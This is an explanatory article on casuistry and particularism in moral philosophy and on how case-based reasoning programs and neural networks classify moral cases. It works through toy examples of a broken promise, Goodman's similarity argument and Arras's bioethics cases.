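# Casuistry, case-based reasoning and neural-network classification of moral cases

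## Moral reasoning from cases, and how it reached computer science

Casuistry is moral reasoning that settles a new case by comparing it with cases whose verdicts people already accept. A case is a described situation that calls for a moral judgment; a judged case also has a verdict and sometimes reasons. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have built programs that work from judged cases. Some compare one dilemma with another or search a store of past decisions. Others infer a general rule from examples, and some are neural networks that learn to classify cases as permissible or impermissible. These programs are a minority tradition. According to the survey chapter *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), much of the computational work on moral decisions uses rule-based systems rooted in formal logic, with case-based and neural-network models as a complement.

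### A verdict from a principle, a verdict from a case

A woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. The friend has hired a van and must be out by evening. That morning the woman's sister falls ill and asks for a lift to hospital.

Someone who reasons from principle starts with a general statement, such as "a person may break a promise to prevent serious harm", checks that the facts meet its condition, and concludes that the woman may drive her sister. Someone who reasons from cases starts with other broken promises. Last winter the woman's brother missed a dinner because he stopped to help at a road accident, and everyone thought he did right. The summer before, a cousin backed out of helping with a move because he got a better invitation, and everyone thought he behaved badly. The hospital trip is more like the accident than the invitation, so she may go. The two old cases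 are precedents, past judged cases that support a new judgment. They are also paradigm cases, because nobody disputes their verdicts and they are clear enough to judge other cases against.

The second line of reasoning used no stated rule, but it required someone to see relevant similarity, meaning likeness in the respects that bear on the verdict. Counting shared details is not enough, because the woman's case and the cousin's both involve a van, boxes and a stranded friend, and by that count the hospital trip resembles the cousin's case far more than the brother's. Particularists and generalists disagree about whether a person can see relevant similarity without relying on some unstated principle. Particularists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, deny that moral judgment depends on a supply of principles, while generalists affirm it.

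### The fall and revival of casuistry

Medieval churchmen developed casuistry to apply general religious precepts to particular situations. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries its practitioners produced a large literature on lying, usury and the limits of revenge. Its reputation then collapsed. Blaise Pascal attacked confessors who let rich penitents off lightly, and in 1738 Viscount Bolingbroke wrote that casuistry "destroys, by distinctions and exceptions, all morality". The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), attributes the decline after 1650 to a fault in how people practised the method, which let rival casuists easily "justify" opposite conclusions by competing arguments of the same form.

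In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to revive casuistry, arguing that the problem was its abuse rather than the method itself. They held that moral understanding consists primarily in recognizing typical cases of fairness, cruelty or truth-telling, whose merits even a small child can see. Beauchamp compares the authority of such cases to that of legal precedent, where one judge's decision can bind other judges who face similar facts.

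The book grew out of committee work. In 1974 the US Congress provided for a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, after scandals such as the one at Tuskegee, Alabama. According to Bioethics Today's *In Memoriam A Tribute to Tom L Beauchamp 1939 2025*, the government sponsored studies there of untreated syphilis in hundreds of African American men. Jonsen, then a Roman Catholic priest, was a commissioner, and Toulmin was a staff philosopher. In a 2004 interview for the US Department of Health and Human Services, Toulmin recalled that their work on the commission led them to write about casuistry.

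Much of the revival rests on a story that Toulmin (1982) had already told in *Equity and Principles*. Eleven commissioners, five of them scientists and the rest lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, had to say when researchers could experiment on groups such as young children and prisoners. Onlookers expected them to disagree widely. The commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with clearer and easier classes. They disagreed when they asked which principles justified the results, with Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and Humanists to Humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were surer of their particular judgments, for example about consent procedures for research on five-year-olds, than of any principle that supposedly supported them. In his view, the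 principles connected the judgments to each commissioner's wider beliefs rather than providing their foundation.

The commissioners did agree on principles, at least as labels. Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022), in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, describe a conference in February 1976 at which one commissioner proposed seven principles, Toulmin proposed an eighth, and the group settled on three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Toulmin then wrote the first draft of the Belmont Report, which made those three principles famous. Beauchamp, who took over the drafting, recalls "complete agreement" on the three words in a 2004 HHS interview, *Tom Beauchamp*, but what the words meant and how the principles related to one another remained open questions. This is compatible with Toulmin's observation that the commissioners were surer of verdicts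 than of grounds, but the contrast is weaker than in the popular version, in which they agreed on cases and disagreed on principles.

The two men also differ on how much the comparison with clear cases achieved. Toulmin told HHS that Tuskegee gave the commissioners an undoubted wrong against which they could compare harder questions, as a paradigm case should. (He misremembered the study as a series of injections with cancerous substances.) Beauchamp told HHS that he did not think Tuskegee had helped the commission much in deciding about fetuses, children or prisoners. Both were speaking more than twenty-five years after the work ended, and each had by then argued in print for his own side. The commission is therefore better evidence that people can agree on verdicts without a shared theory than that comparing cases produced the agreement.

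Toulmin's lecture also gives a reason to doubt that the method works everywhere. Following the legal historian Peter Stein, he describes early Rome, where for some three centuries a college of priests decided disputes without citing any rules. Rome was then a small city whose people shared ideas of fairness and trusted the priests. Rules came in as the city grew, because the caseload required junior judges whom people trusted less, law schools needed something they could teach, and foreign peoples with other customs came under Roman authority. Judgment from cases seems to need a shared set of accepted verdicts, which a large, mixed society may not have.

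### Strong's five steps

A programmer needs more than praise of practical wisdom. The medical ethicist Carson Strong supplied something closer to a recipe in a chapter of 1988, and McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, took it as their starting point. In their summary, a person who faces a moral problem should:

1. Find the middle-level principles and the duties attached to particular roles that bear on the situation.
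2. List the possible courses of action.
3. Work out the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. These are the factors, and looking at other cases of the type helps to find them.
4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or imagined, in which that option would be justifiable, together with the middle-level principle that would justify it.
5. Compare the problem with the paradigms and determine which one it is "closest to", judged by the factors present.

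A middle-level principle, such as "keep your promises" or "help your family in need", is more specific than an ethical theory but more general than a verdict on a single case. In the example of the house move, the options are to help the friend or to drive the sister. The factors include how urgent the illness is, whether the sister could take a taxi, and what the friend stands to lose. The brother's accident can serve as the paradigm for breaking the promise, and a case where the sister wants a lift to the shops could serve as the paradigm for keeping it. The actual case lies between the two, and is closer to the shopping case if the hospital appointment is routine and a neighbour is free to drive.

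Strong's method still uses principles, which appear in its first and fourth steps. A later defence of principles, *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts*, argues that his casuistry closely resembles specification, in which one adds detail to a general principle until it gives guidance in the situation at hand. Beauchamp objects to casuists in general that facts alone do not connect one case to the next, and that some norm of moral relevance is needed to do so. Strong's third step allows for such a norm, but the reasoner has to supply it.

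The fifth step is the hardest to program because there is no formula for which paradigm is "closest". A case may share three minor factors with one paradigm and a single grave factor with the other, and counting shared factors would then pick the wrong precedent.

McLaren and Ashley nevertheless saw ethics as a good subject for this kind of program. They call it a weak analytic domain, one in which people must argue for their decisions but cannot prove the right answer by deduction. Law is another, and lawyers already argue by analogy with decided cases. Bruce McLaren's *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) gives further reasons why logic is a poor fit, including that ethical principles are too abstract to apply by formal deduction and that philosophers disagree about which theory is best.

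### The case-based reasoning cycle

Artificial intelligence already had a method for working from past examples, called case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem by finding stored cases and adapting or comparing them. In 1994 Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza gave the standard description of CBR as a cycle of four steps. A help desk for broken printers illustrates this cycle.

The program first **retrieves** the stored faults most like the new one. It **reuses** the old solution, adjusting it where the new printer differs. Someone then tries the solution, and the program or its user **revises** it if it fails. Finally, the program **retains** the new problem and its tested solution as another stored case.

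Retrieval depends on how the program describes cases and measures their similarity, so the difficulty in Strong's fifth step arises at the start of the cycle. Revision raises a problem specific to ethics, because no test can show that a moral verdict was mistaken in the way a test can show that a printer is still broken. A person or a board has to judge the verdict instead. Retention then matters more, because a bad verdict, once stored, becomes a precedent for later ones. Beauchamp makes the same complaint about human casuistry. He argues that a poor analogy at the outset can send a line of cases in a disastrous direction, and that casuists have no clear method for preventing it.

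### How a neural classifier learns from cases

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into a verdict. Training adjusts the function until its verdicts match those in the examples. The trained network then applies the function to new cases without looking up past ones.

Someone must first code each case as numbers. Take three yes-or-no questions about a broken promise: did someone need urgent help, did the other party lose a great deal, and did the promise-breaker gain by it? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the brother's accident becomes (1, 0, 0) and the cousin's better invitation (0, 0, 1). The simplest network multiplies each number *x* by an adjustable weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

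output = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*))

An output above 0.5 counts as "permissible". If the weights and *b* all start at zero, every case scores exactly 0.5. The correct score for the accident is 1, so the error is 0.5, and a simple training procedure adds that amount to *b* and to the weight of each feature present, here *w*₁. The invitation now scores 0.62 but should score 0, so the procedure subtracts 0.62 from *b* and from *w*₃. After this one pass, the accident scores 0.59 and the invitation 0.32, so both are classified correctly, and further passes widen the gap between them.

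The hospital trip, coded (1, 1, 0) because the friend with the van loses a great deal, also scores 0.59, so the network classes it as permissible. That verdict may well be right, but the output would be the same if the friend lost nothing. Neither training case involved a serious loss to the other party, so the procedure left *w*₂ at zero.

Larger networks put layers of such units between the input and the output. The numbers in these middle layers give each case a position, and cases that the network treats alike tend to lie close together. This arrangement is the network's similarity space. Many later systems also take the text of a case directly and learn how to turn its words into useful numbers. This removes the need to choose the factors by hand, but it also leaves no list of them to inspect.

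A network with enough weights can match every verdict it trained on and still do badly on new cases. Researchers therefore divide their judged cases into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they keep back until training is over. A high test score shows that the network usually agrees with the people who supplied the verdicts when the cases resemble its training cases, but it doesn't show whether those people judged well.

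### Four different tasks

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, classify CBR, supervised learning and one form of rule induction as bottom-up methods. They also note that systems in the field have different goals, such as distinguishing ethical acts from unethical ones, advising people or imitating their decisions. For programs that work from cases, it helps to identify the inputs and outputs.

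Some programs compare two cases. Given the hospital trip and the road accident, such a program should list the reasons the cases share and how the cases differ. It need not reach a decision, and may end with good arguments on both sides. A retrieval program takes one case and returns others from a store. It can return both the accident and the better invitation, and the user must then work out which of them should govern.

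Other programs produce a rule that fits a batch of judged cases. People can read and dispute the rule, which is an advantage, but even a rule that fits every case in the batch may give the wrong verdict on a new one. A classifier gives only a verdict. It might score well because the wrongful acts in its data happen to have longer descriptions, and no one could tell that from the score alone.

Researchers measure success by experts' ratings of a comparison, by overlap with the precedents that experts cited, or by agreement with verdicts on a test set. A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. For example, a program that retrieves the right precedent may be unable to apply it, and a classifier may give the right answer without being able to explain it.

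### From 1988 to 2026

Strong's procedure and *The Abuse of Casuistry* both appeared in 1988. By 1995 McLaren and Ashley had built Truth-Teller, which compares pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth. This is the kind of comparison required in Strong's fifth step, but the program does not cover his whole procedure. By 1999 there was also SIROCCO, a program that retrieves precedents in engineering ethics. In 2006 Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson presented MedEthEx, a prototype adviser in medical ethics that uses a rule induced from judged cases. Between 2006 and 2010 Marcello Guarini published his experiments with small neural networks trained on cases of killing and letting die.

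Around 2020, researchers began to collect large numbers of moral judgments from the general public and train text classifiers on them. Zhong and colleagues list several such projects from 2020 and 2021. From about 2023, researchers returned to the older idea of precedent by giving large language models judged cases to guide their answers. By 2026 they were also using the models to retrieve precedents, the task for which McLaren had built SIROCCO.

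## The particularist argument that moral judgment needs no principles

Strong's five-step method of casuistry uses principles in two of its steps. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that a competent moral judge could do without them. He developed this view in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and stated it most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), where he wrote that moral thought does not depend on "a suitable supply of moral principles" (quoted in Marrone, 2021, *A particularistic moral mind*). This claim could hold even if a few true principles existed and people found them useful.

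In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy distinguishes two senses of "moral principle". Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain kind is right, or wrong, all things considered. Read this way, "breaking a promise is wrong" means that the woman who lets down her friend with the van to drive her sister to hospital acts wrongly. Under a contributory, or pro tanto, principle, a feature always counts for or against an act. The broken promise then counts against the hospital trip, but the sister's illness may outweigh it. W. D. Ross built his moral theory of 1930 on contributory principles, such as duties to keep promises, to be just and to avoid harm, any of which another duty can outweigh.

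Overall principles are easier to refute than contributory ones. Suppose all acts of kind A are wrong under one principle, and all acts of kind B are right under another. A single act of both kinds refutes at least one of the principles. A morality made up of several overall principles therefore cannot allow real conflict between reasons, because any apparent conflict means that at least one principle is false. Classical utilitarianism avoids this problem by having only one principle, but Dancy rejects it because he thinks more than one sort of thing matters. He agrees with Ross up to this point, but disputes the word "always" in the contributory standard.

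### Reasons that change direction

Dancy disputes it by appealing to the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The opposing view, atomism, is that a reason counts in the same direction wherever it occurs. According to a review in the TLS, Dancy calls the associated picture of judgment the "kitchen-scales model", in which each reason has a fixed weight and the judge adds up the weights.

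Dancy's best-known example is about colour perception rather than morality. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you also believe that you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red look is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy insists that it is then no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, not even a weak one outweighed by a stronger one. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life.

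Cecchini (2020), in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, sets out the argument that extends holism to ethics. Ordinary reasons are holistic, and moral reasons are not a special kind of reason, so moral reasons are holistic too and none of them is invariant. Dancy supports the second premise by pointing out that nobody can say with any confidence which reasons are moral, so it would be odd if moral reasons had their own logic. He also gives moral examples. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it. Someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises may have no reason to keep them. In the essay *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, a borrower learns that what he borrowed was stolen, and it would be wrong for him to return it to the thief.

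Cecchini, a generalist, disputes both premises. He argues that technical reasons can be invariant. His example is that boiling water is a reason to add salt and pasta, whatever the quantities. This example is weak, because someone boiling water for tea has no reason to add either. His better objection is that a generalist can redescribe the drug example as one general reason overriding another. This seems wrong for the drug, because a person who is sure of its effects has no remaining reason to think that the thing is red. It is more plausible in ethics. If you have promised a friend a lift and then learn that he is planning a terrorist attack, your promise may have stopped counting, or it may still count but be heavily outweighed. The verdict is the same either way, so we cannot decide between Dancy and Ross here from verdicts alone. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that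 Dancy's examples concern reasons that rest on deeper ones, and that causing suffering to a non-rational being seems to count against an act in every case.

Dancy's thesis could survive without some of these examples, because it concerns what moral thought depends on. The more important step in his argument concerns how anyone could know a contributory standard. Ross held that once we see that a promise matters in one case, we can immediately tell that promises matter in all cases. Dancy asks what we could see in a single case that would let us know this about all the others. The standard answer is that a feature matters here if it would settle any case in which it was the only relevant feature. Dancy replies that this is true of every feature. The test makes no sense without the word "relevant", since no act has just one feature. He compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution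 to a win by imagining the match with nobody else on the field.

Dancy concludes that a judge can see what matters in the present case without knowing that it matters everywhere. Earlier cases still help, because they show what to look out for. A judge may think "this mattered there, so it might well matter here", but may not infer that it must. This is a looser use of precedent than a casuist would want, because an accepted verdict that only suggests what might matter puts very little constraint on the next one.

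### Default reasons

Holism needs a distinction between a reason and the conditions that allow it to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark to explain Dancy's vocabulary. The remark's humour may be a reason to make it. A receptive audience enables the humour to be a reason but is not itself a further reason. The remark's offensiveness may defeat the reason altogether, and an overly sombre mood may strengthen it.

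So far every feature is on a par. Pain can count against an act, and in a strange enough context so can the colour of someone's shoelaces. *Turning on Default Reasons* calls this a flattened moral landscape. Dancy's remedy is the default reason, a consideration that gives a reason "unless something prevents it from being so", as quoted in a review of *Ethics Without Principles*. Pain is bad by default, so an explanation is needed only when it is not bad, whereas the colour of shoelaces needs an explanation whenever it matters.

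This lets particularists say that pain is bad in general without saying that it is always bad. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing the distinction are either implausible or too weak to restore the difference between pain and shoelaces. The definition is also awkward, because "Pain counts against an act unless something prevents it" looks very much like a principle with an open-ended exception. Dancy's best defence is that the definition does not specify what could prevent pain from counting, so applying it still takes the judgment that a principle was supposed to replace.

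### Principles that list their own exceptions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two leading generalists, accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it leads to particularism. For example, one principle might be that a promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless the other party extorted it or the act is itself immoral. This is still a principle, even though it makes promises count in some cases and not in others, as holism requires. McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant, for whom the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when both the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law.

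This seems decisive against the direct inference from holism to particularism. Dancy replies that the list of exceptions in such a principle has no obvious stopping point, because each new counterexample adds a clause. He adds that even if the list were complete, the promise would still be the only reason to act, since nobody keeps a promise *because* it was free of duress. The full list would guarantee that a reason is present, but Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee. He says that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles that happen to exist are "cosmic accidents".

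The point about guarantees is correct, but the generalist can reply that such a guarantee is what he meant by a principle. McKeever and Ridge respond similarly to the charge that such principles would be accidental. If goodness is non-malicious pleasure, then pleasure counts in some cases and not in others, and the principle specifying which cases is not accidental. Holism therefore leaves open whether the list of exceptions is finite.

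### The pattern objection

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith begin with a moral judgment that changes as we learn more. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think the act wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life, and think the act right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and think it wrong again. So moral judgment responds to facts that we can describe without moral words.

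People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, the examples would be no guide to the next case. For example, if a teacher tossed a coin for each of a hundred acts and called the ones that came up heads "blick", a pupil could memorize all hundred and still be unable to tell whether the next act was blick. If right acts do share a pattern, a learner can pick it up, but a statement of that pattern is a moral principle. So if people can learn the word, particularism is false.

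The objection does not require atomism, since its proponents can allow that a promise counts for an act in one case and against it in another, as long as these changes fit a larger pattern. Some particularists answer the objection directly. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends the thesis that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common, and finds no compelling argument against it.

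Dancy responded to the charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He grants for the sake of argument that people learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must resemble each other in ways that only a generalist can accept. His encyclopedia entry illustrates the idea with the word "and". English speakers say "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and, to a child found downstairs at midnight, "And what do you think you are doing?" Someone who knew only that "and" joins two statements would not be a competent speaker. According to Dancy, a competent speaker knows a range of contributions the word can make, with no core meaning behind them. Someone who understands cruelty likewise knows a range of differences cruelty can make, and can recognize a new one.

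The comparison shows that a person can master a concept that has no single defining feature, but not that the range has no pattern. If a speaker can extend "and" to sentences she has never heard, something about the old sentences has prepared her for the new ones, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith ask what it is. Dancy says little about this. *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism* criticizes him for treating the ability to grasp reasons as primitive in 2004, which leaves it unexplained.

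### Why neural networks looked like an answer

A trained neural network is a physical example of the ability that Dancy left unexplained. It learns from examples and classifies cases it was not trained on, without storing any sentence of the form "promises bind unless ...". Dancy suggested in 1999 and again in 2004 that such networks might help explain how people could learn right from wrong without principles.

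The simplest kind of network won't serve his purpose. The one-layer promise network described earlier works like Dancy's kitchen scales, because it gives each feature a fixed weight. Adding a feature to a case moves the total by the same amount whatever else is present, so a feature that counts towards "permissible" in one case will count towards it in every case.

A middle layer changes this, as the drug example shows. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the thing looks red and 0 if it looks blue, and let *x*₂ be 1 if the observer has taken the drug and 0 if not. Two middle units each add *x*₁ and *x*₂. Unit *h*₁ outputs 1 when the sum is at least 1, unit *h*₂ outputs 1 when the sum is 2, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network's output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, and a result above 0.5 means "red".

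| Looks red (*x*₁) | Drug taken (*x*₂) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | blue |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | red |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | red |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | blue |

A red look raises the output from 0 to 1 without the drug but lowers it from 1 to −1 with the drug. The same feature counts for "red" in one context and against it in another, so holism is compatible with an entirely mechanical process.

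Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind and of science, had already based a theory of knowledge on neural networks in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989). According to McCauley's review *Brainwork*, much of the book depends on a "prototype activation" model of how brains represent things. A prototype is the centre of a cluster of cases in the network's similarity space, and the network recognizes a new case by placing it near that centre. Moral knowledge, on this view, consists largely of well-placed prototypes. A child who has heard adults call many divisions of cake unfair forms a region of similarity space for such cases, and a rigged card game may fall there too, although nobody has told her what unfairness is. Churchland later used this idea against the traditional search for valid rules and their source. His paper *Rules* argues that theories of moral knowledge have focused on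 this search throughout history, and that this focus faces several problems.

Churchland and Dancy both dislike rules, but they disagree about whether moral judgment relies on core cases. Dancy says that a competent judge needs no limited set of paradigm cases and does not understand new uses of a concept by their similarity to a core use. Churchland's prototypes are such a core, even if nobody can put them into words. His account suits the casuist better because it explains how a clear case can govern similar ones. But it shares the casuist's difficulty, since it works only if the network's distances between cases match their relevant similarities.

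Dancy called the trained judge's ability "contentless" in 1993, but many of his sympathizers, including Jay Garfield, wanted to say what sort of ability it is. Garfield's chapter *Particularity and Principle* (2000) belongs to a line of work that treats moral knowledge as a skill. Principles have a modest place in this work, because the skill includes applying generalizations that have exceptions. Aristotle had a similar view, and DeMoss argues in *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain* that a brain trained to recognize patterns could have the practical wisdom that Aristotle thought came from good habits.

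### What the networks prove about rules

The claim that a network works without rules can mean that no rule is written into it, that no rule describes what it does, or that no rule short enough for people to use describes what it does. Only the last meaning gives the particularist much support.

No rule is written in the network, and the weights in the drug example contain no statement about drugs or colours. This shows only how the network stores what it has learned, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith were asking whether the cases have a pattern. McKeever and Ridge point out that people can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar consists of rules. Both sides would therefore expect an experienced judge to decide quickly without consciously applying rules.

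A rule does describe what a trained network does, because its weights and the instructions for combining them fix a verdict for every possible input. A very short rule describes the drug network: the thing is red if exactly one of the two features is present. A network also could not succeed on new cases that had nothing in common with the old ones. It would do no better than the pupil on the coin-tossing teacher's hundred acts. So networks support one half of the pattern objection, that learning from examples requires a pattern.

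Neural networks also pose a problem for a view that Selim Berker attributes to particularists, that no finite formula takes us from the reasons in a situation to the overall verdict. Berker (2007) argues that if this view were true, it would be hard to say what "counting in favour" of an act means. If particularists give the view up, he thinks, they are left with many exceptionless principles. A network is a finite formula of this kind, so a particularist who offers one as a model of the moral judge has given up the view and must explain why the formula isn't a principle.

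The explanation has to be about how long a generalization is and whether people can use it. Particularists and their opponents already agree that some true generalizations are too unwieldy to count as principles. Almost everyone accepts that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, so one could, in theory, list every possible situation with its verdict. Nobody calls such a list a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. With only 20 yes-or-no features, the list would have 1,048,576 entries. The weights of a large network are much like this list. They determine a verdict for every case, but no person could learn them, apply them or cite them to justify a verdict.

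Particularists therefore have to claim that no rule of usable length describes what a good judge does, whether the rule is an overall principle or a contributory standard. A network's verdicts might be too complicated for any short overall rule even though harm counted against an act in every case. That would fit Ross's theory rather than Dancy's. If a short rule did turn up, Dancy could still call it a cosmic accident, but this would be hard to believe if the rule held in every case a competent judge could think of.

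Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that a long principle is still a principle. The disagreement is then partly about the word "principle". Both sides can accept that learners pick up a pattern, but they differ over whether to call it a principle if nobody can state it. There is also a substantial question about how simple the pattern is. The lack of written rules in a network doesn't settle it, because the drug network has none and its outputs still follow a one-line rule.

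McKeever and Ridge argue that the moral pattern must be fairly simple because a wise person judges reliably across a wide range of new circumstances. They say this would be impossible unless a limited number of considerations could serve as reasons, with a limited number of enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways. Critics answer that people acquire knowledge in other fields without any such principles, and that McKeever and Ridge exaggerate what wise people can do. In *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), Uri Leibowitz finds the case for generalism unconvincing and proposes a particularist account of how someone knows that a given act is right. A more modest view is that wisdom is a skill that applies widely but can fail in utterly novel circumstances.

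Trained networks fit the modest view well, as the promise network did when it did not respond to a kind of loss absent from its training cases. This does not vindicate Dancy, because a network that used a short list of contributory standards could fail on unfamiliar cases in the same way. Finding out whether a network uses such a list requires training one on moral cases and examining its internal workings. Guarini (2010) did this with small networks in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, looking for "surveyable" standards, meaning ones of restricted length and complexity. The results led Guarini to doubt Dancy's suggestion.

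## What makes two moral cases relevantly similar

A person or program that judges from cases has to match a new case with the right old ones. The maxim "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance on this until someone decides which similarities and differences count, because any two cases are alike in countless respects and different in countless others. For example, the woman's hospital trip and her cousin's better invitation both left a friend stranded with a van, but both also happened nearer to the Earth than to the Moon, which is morally irrelevant.

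### Goodman's argument

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman puts the problem in its most general form in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). Sharing one property can't be enough to make two things similar, because then everything would be similar to everything else. Nor can similarity require sharing every property, because then no two things would be similar. Goodman argues that counting shared properties doesn't measure how similar two things are either, because every pair of things has exactly the same number of properties in common.

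His proof treats a property as the class of things that have it. Suppose the world contains only the hospital trip, the brother's road accident and the cousin's invitation. The hospital trip and the accident are both in the class of just those two and the class of all three, so they share two properties. The hospital trip and the invitation also share two. In a world of *n* things, a class that contains both members of a pair may include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 things, so every pair shares 2^(*n*−2) properties. With twenty cases, any two share 262,144 properties.

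Most of these classes are artificial. Goodman agrees that counting only important properties would be better, but points out that importance varies with the person and the purpose. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about its destination. Similarly, if two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a red one, the colourless ones look most alike. But if one of the colourless liquids is hydrochloric acid and the red one is dyed water, a thirsty person will group them differently.

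Naming the respect in which two cases are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant. If the accident and the hospital trip are similar in that someone needed urgent help, then someone needed urgent help in both, and "similar" adds nothing more. Goodman concluded that "is similar to" functions as "little more than a blank to be filled". Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) quote this phrase in *Respects for Similarity*, their defence of the concept of similarity.

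Psychologists have filled the blank with exact formulas. In Amos Tversky's contrast model of 1977, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

where *A* and *B* are the features of the two things and *f* measures the salience of a set of features. The weights θ, α and β apply to the features that both have, those that only *a* has and those that only *b* has. Let the hospital trip have the features *urgent need*, *stranded friend*, *van* and *boxes*. The accident has *urgent need* and *dinner*, and the invitation has *better offer*, *stranded friend*, *van* and *boxes*. If the three weights are 1 and each feature counts as 1, the hospital trip scores −3 with the accident and 1 with the invitation. Now let *urgent need* and *better offer* count as 5, *stranded friend* as 2 and the other features as ½. The scores become 1.5 with the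 accident and −7 with the invitation. The nearest precedent has changed, and with it the verdict, although the facts and the formula are the same.

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but argue that it varies systematically. People judge a snake and a raccoon much more alike in the context of pets than when given no context. The comparison also helps determine which features people see as shared. People who compared an ambiguous shape with one figure often reported that both had three prongs, but those who compared it with another figure often reported that both had four. This keeps similarity useful as a concept in psychology, but it is less help to someone judging moral cases, because people may systematically find two defendants alike for a morally irrelevant reason, such as their accents.

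### Universalizability and the dilemma of relevance

The philosopher R. M. Hare formulated the moral demand for consistency as a principle he called universalizability. *The Snake and the Roundabout* (Kellogg, 2016) quotes his version, which says that we contradict ourselves if we judge two situations differently while admitting that they have identical universal descriptive properties. These properties exclude references to particular people, so a person cannot consistently excuse in himself what he condemns in someone whose situation is exactly the same.

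Real cases are never identical in this way. A judge who excused the brother and condemned the woman could always cite the van as a difference. To rule this out, universalizability has to apply to cases that match in their *relevant* properties, but it does not identify which properties are relevant. Particularists doubt that anyone could list them all, because they think a further feature may always change how the others count.

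Casuists therefore face a dilemma. If a principle determines which similarities matter, that principle seems to decide the new case, with the precedents merely illustrating it. If nothing determines which similarities matter, the comparison is arbitrary, and a casuist can reach either verdict by choosing a suitable precedent. The bioethicist John Arras, who thought casuistry promising, raised this problem in "Getting Down to Cases" (1991), revised in *Methods in bioethics* (2017). He argues that without what he calls principles of relevance, "the cases would fly apart in all directions".

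His example is whether surgeons may transplant the heart of a newborn with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never forms and the infant soon dies, into a child with a fatal heart defect. Supporters say yes because they compare the newborn to brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compare it to fetuses that cannot survive. The National Commission, whose work inspired the revival of casuistry, judged that research must not shorten the lives of these fetuses, so opponents conclude that surgeons may not take the newborn's heart.

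The newborn resembles the brain-dead patient in that it will never be conscious, and the fetus in that it is alive but certain to die. Finding more shared features will not settle which comparison to follow, because the two sides disagree about which features matter. Arras argues that a casuist who chooses between the comparisons must take a position on what death is, what moral status fetuses have and whether good consequences can justify using a human being. These positions need not form a complete ethical theory, but they go well beyond comparing cases.

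Both sides of the dilemma are a little less damaging to casuists than they look. A principle may establish that being alive matters but not how much, and casuists could then use precedents to decide how much weight to give it. A judge who cannot state a principle is not necessarily choosing at random.

### Paradigms and types of case

Jonsen and Toulmin's answer relies on a community having already sorted many of its cases. A casuist files the new case under a heading such as "termination of treatment", alongside a series of earlier cases. The series ranges from a paradigm of acceptable conduct to a paradigm of unacceptable conduct, and the casuist works out where the new case falls between them.

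Arras illustrates this with a ten-month-old boy in an intensive care unit. He weighed 6.6 pounds, depended on a ventilator, had suffered strokes and could not absorb enough food. The staff felt they were torturing him, but his parents wanted everything done. Parents normally decide such matters. Some years earlier, however, the same unit had overruled parents who said surgery for their fatally ill baby was God's will, because the operation would have been painful and futile. The staff thought the boy's case was closer to that one than to the ordinary case, since treatment was again futile and a heavy burden on the child.

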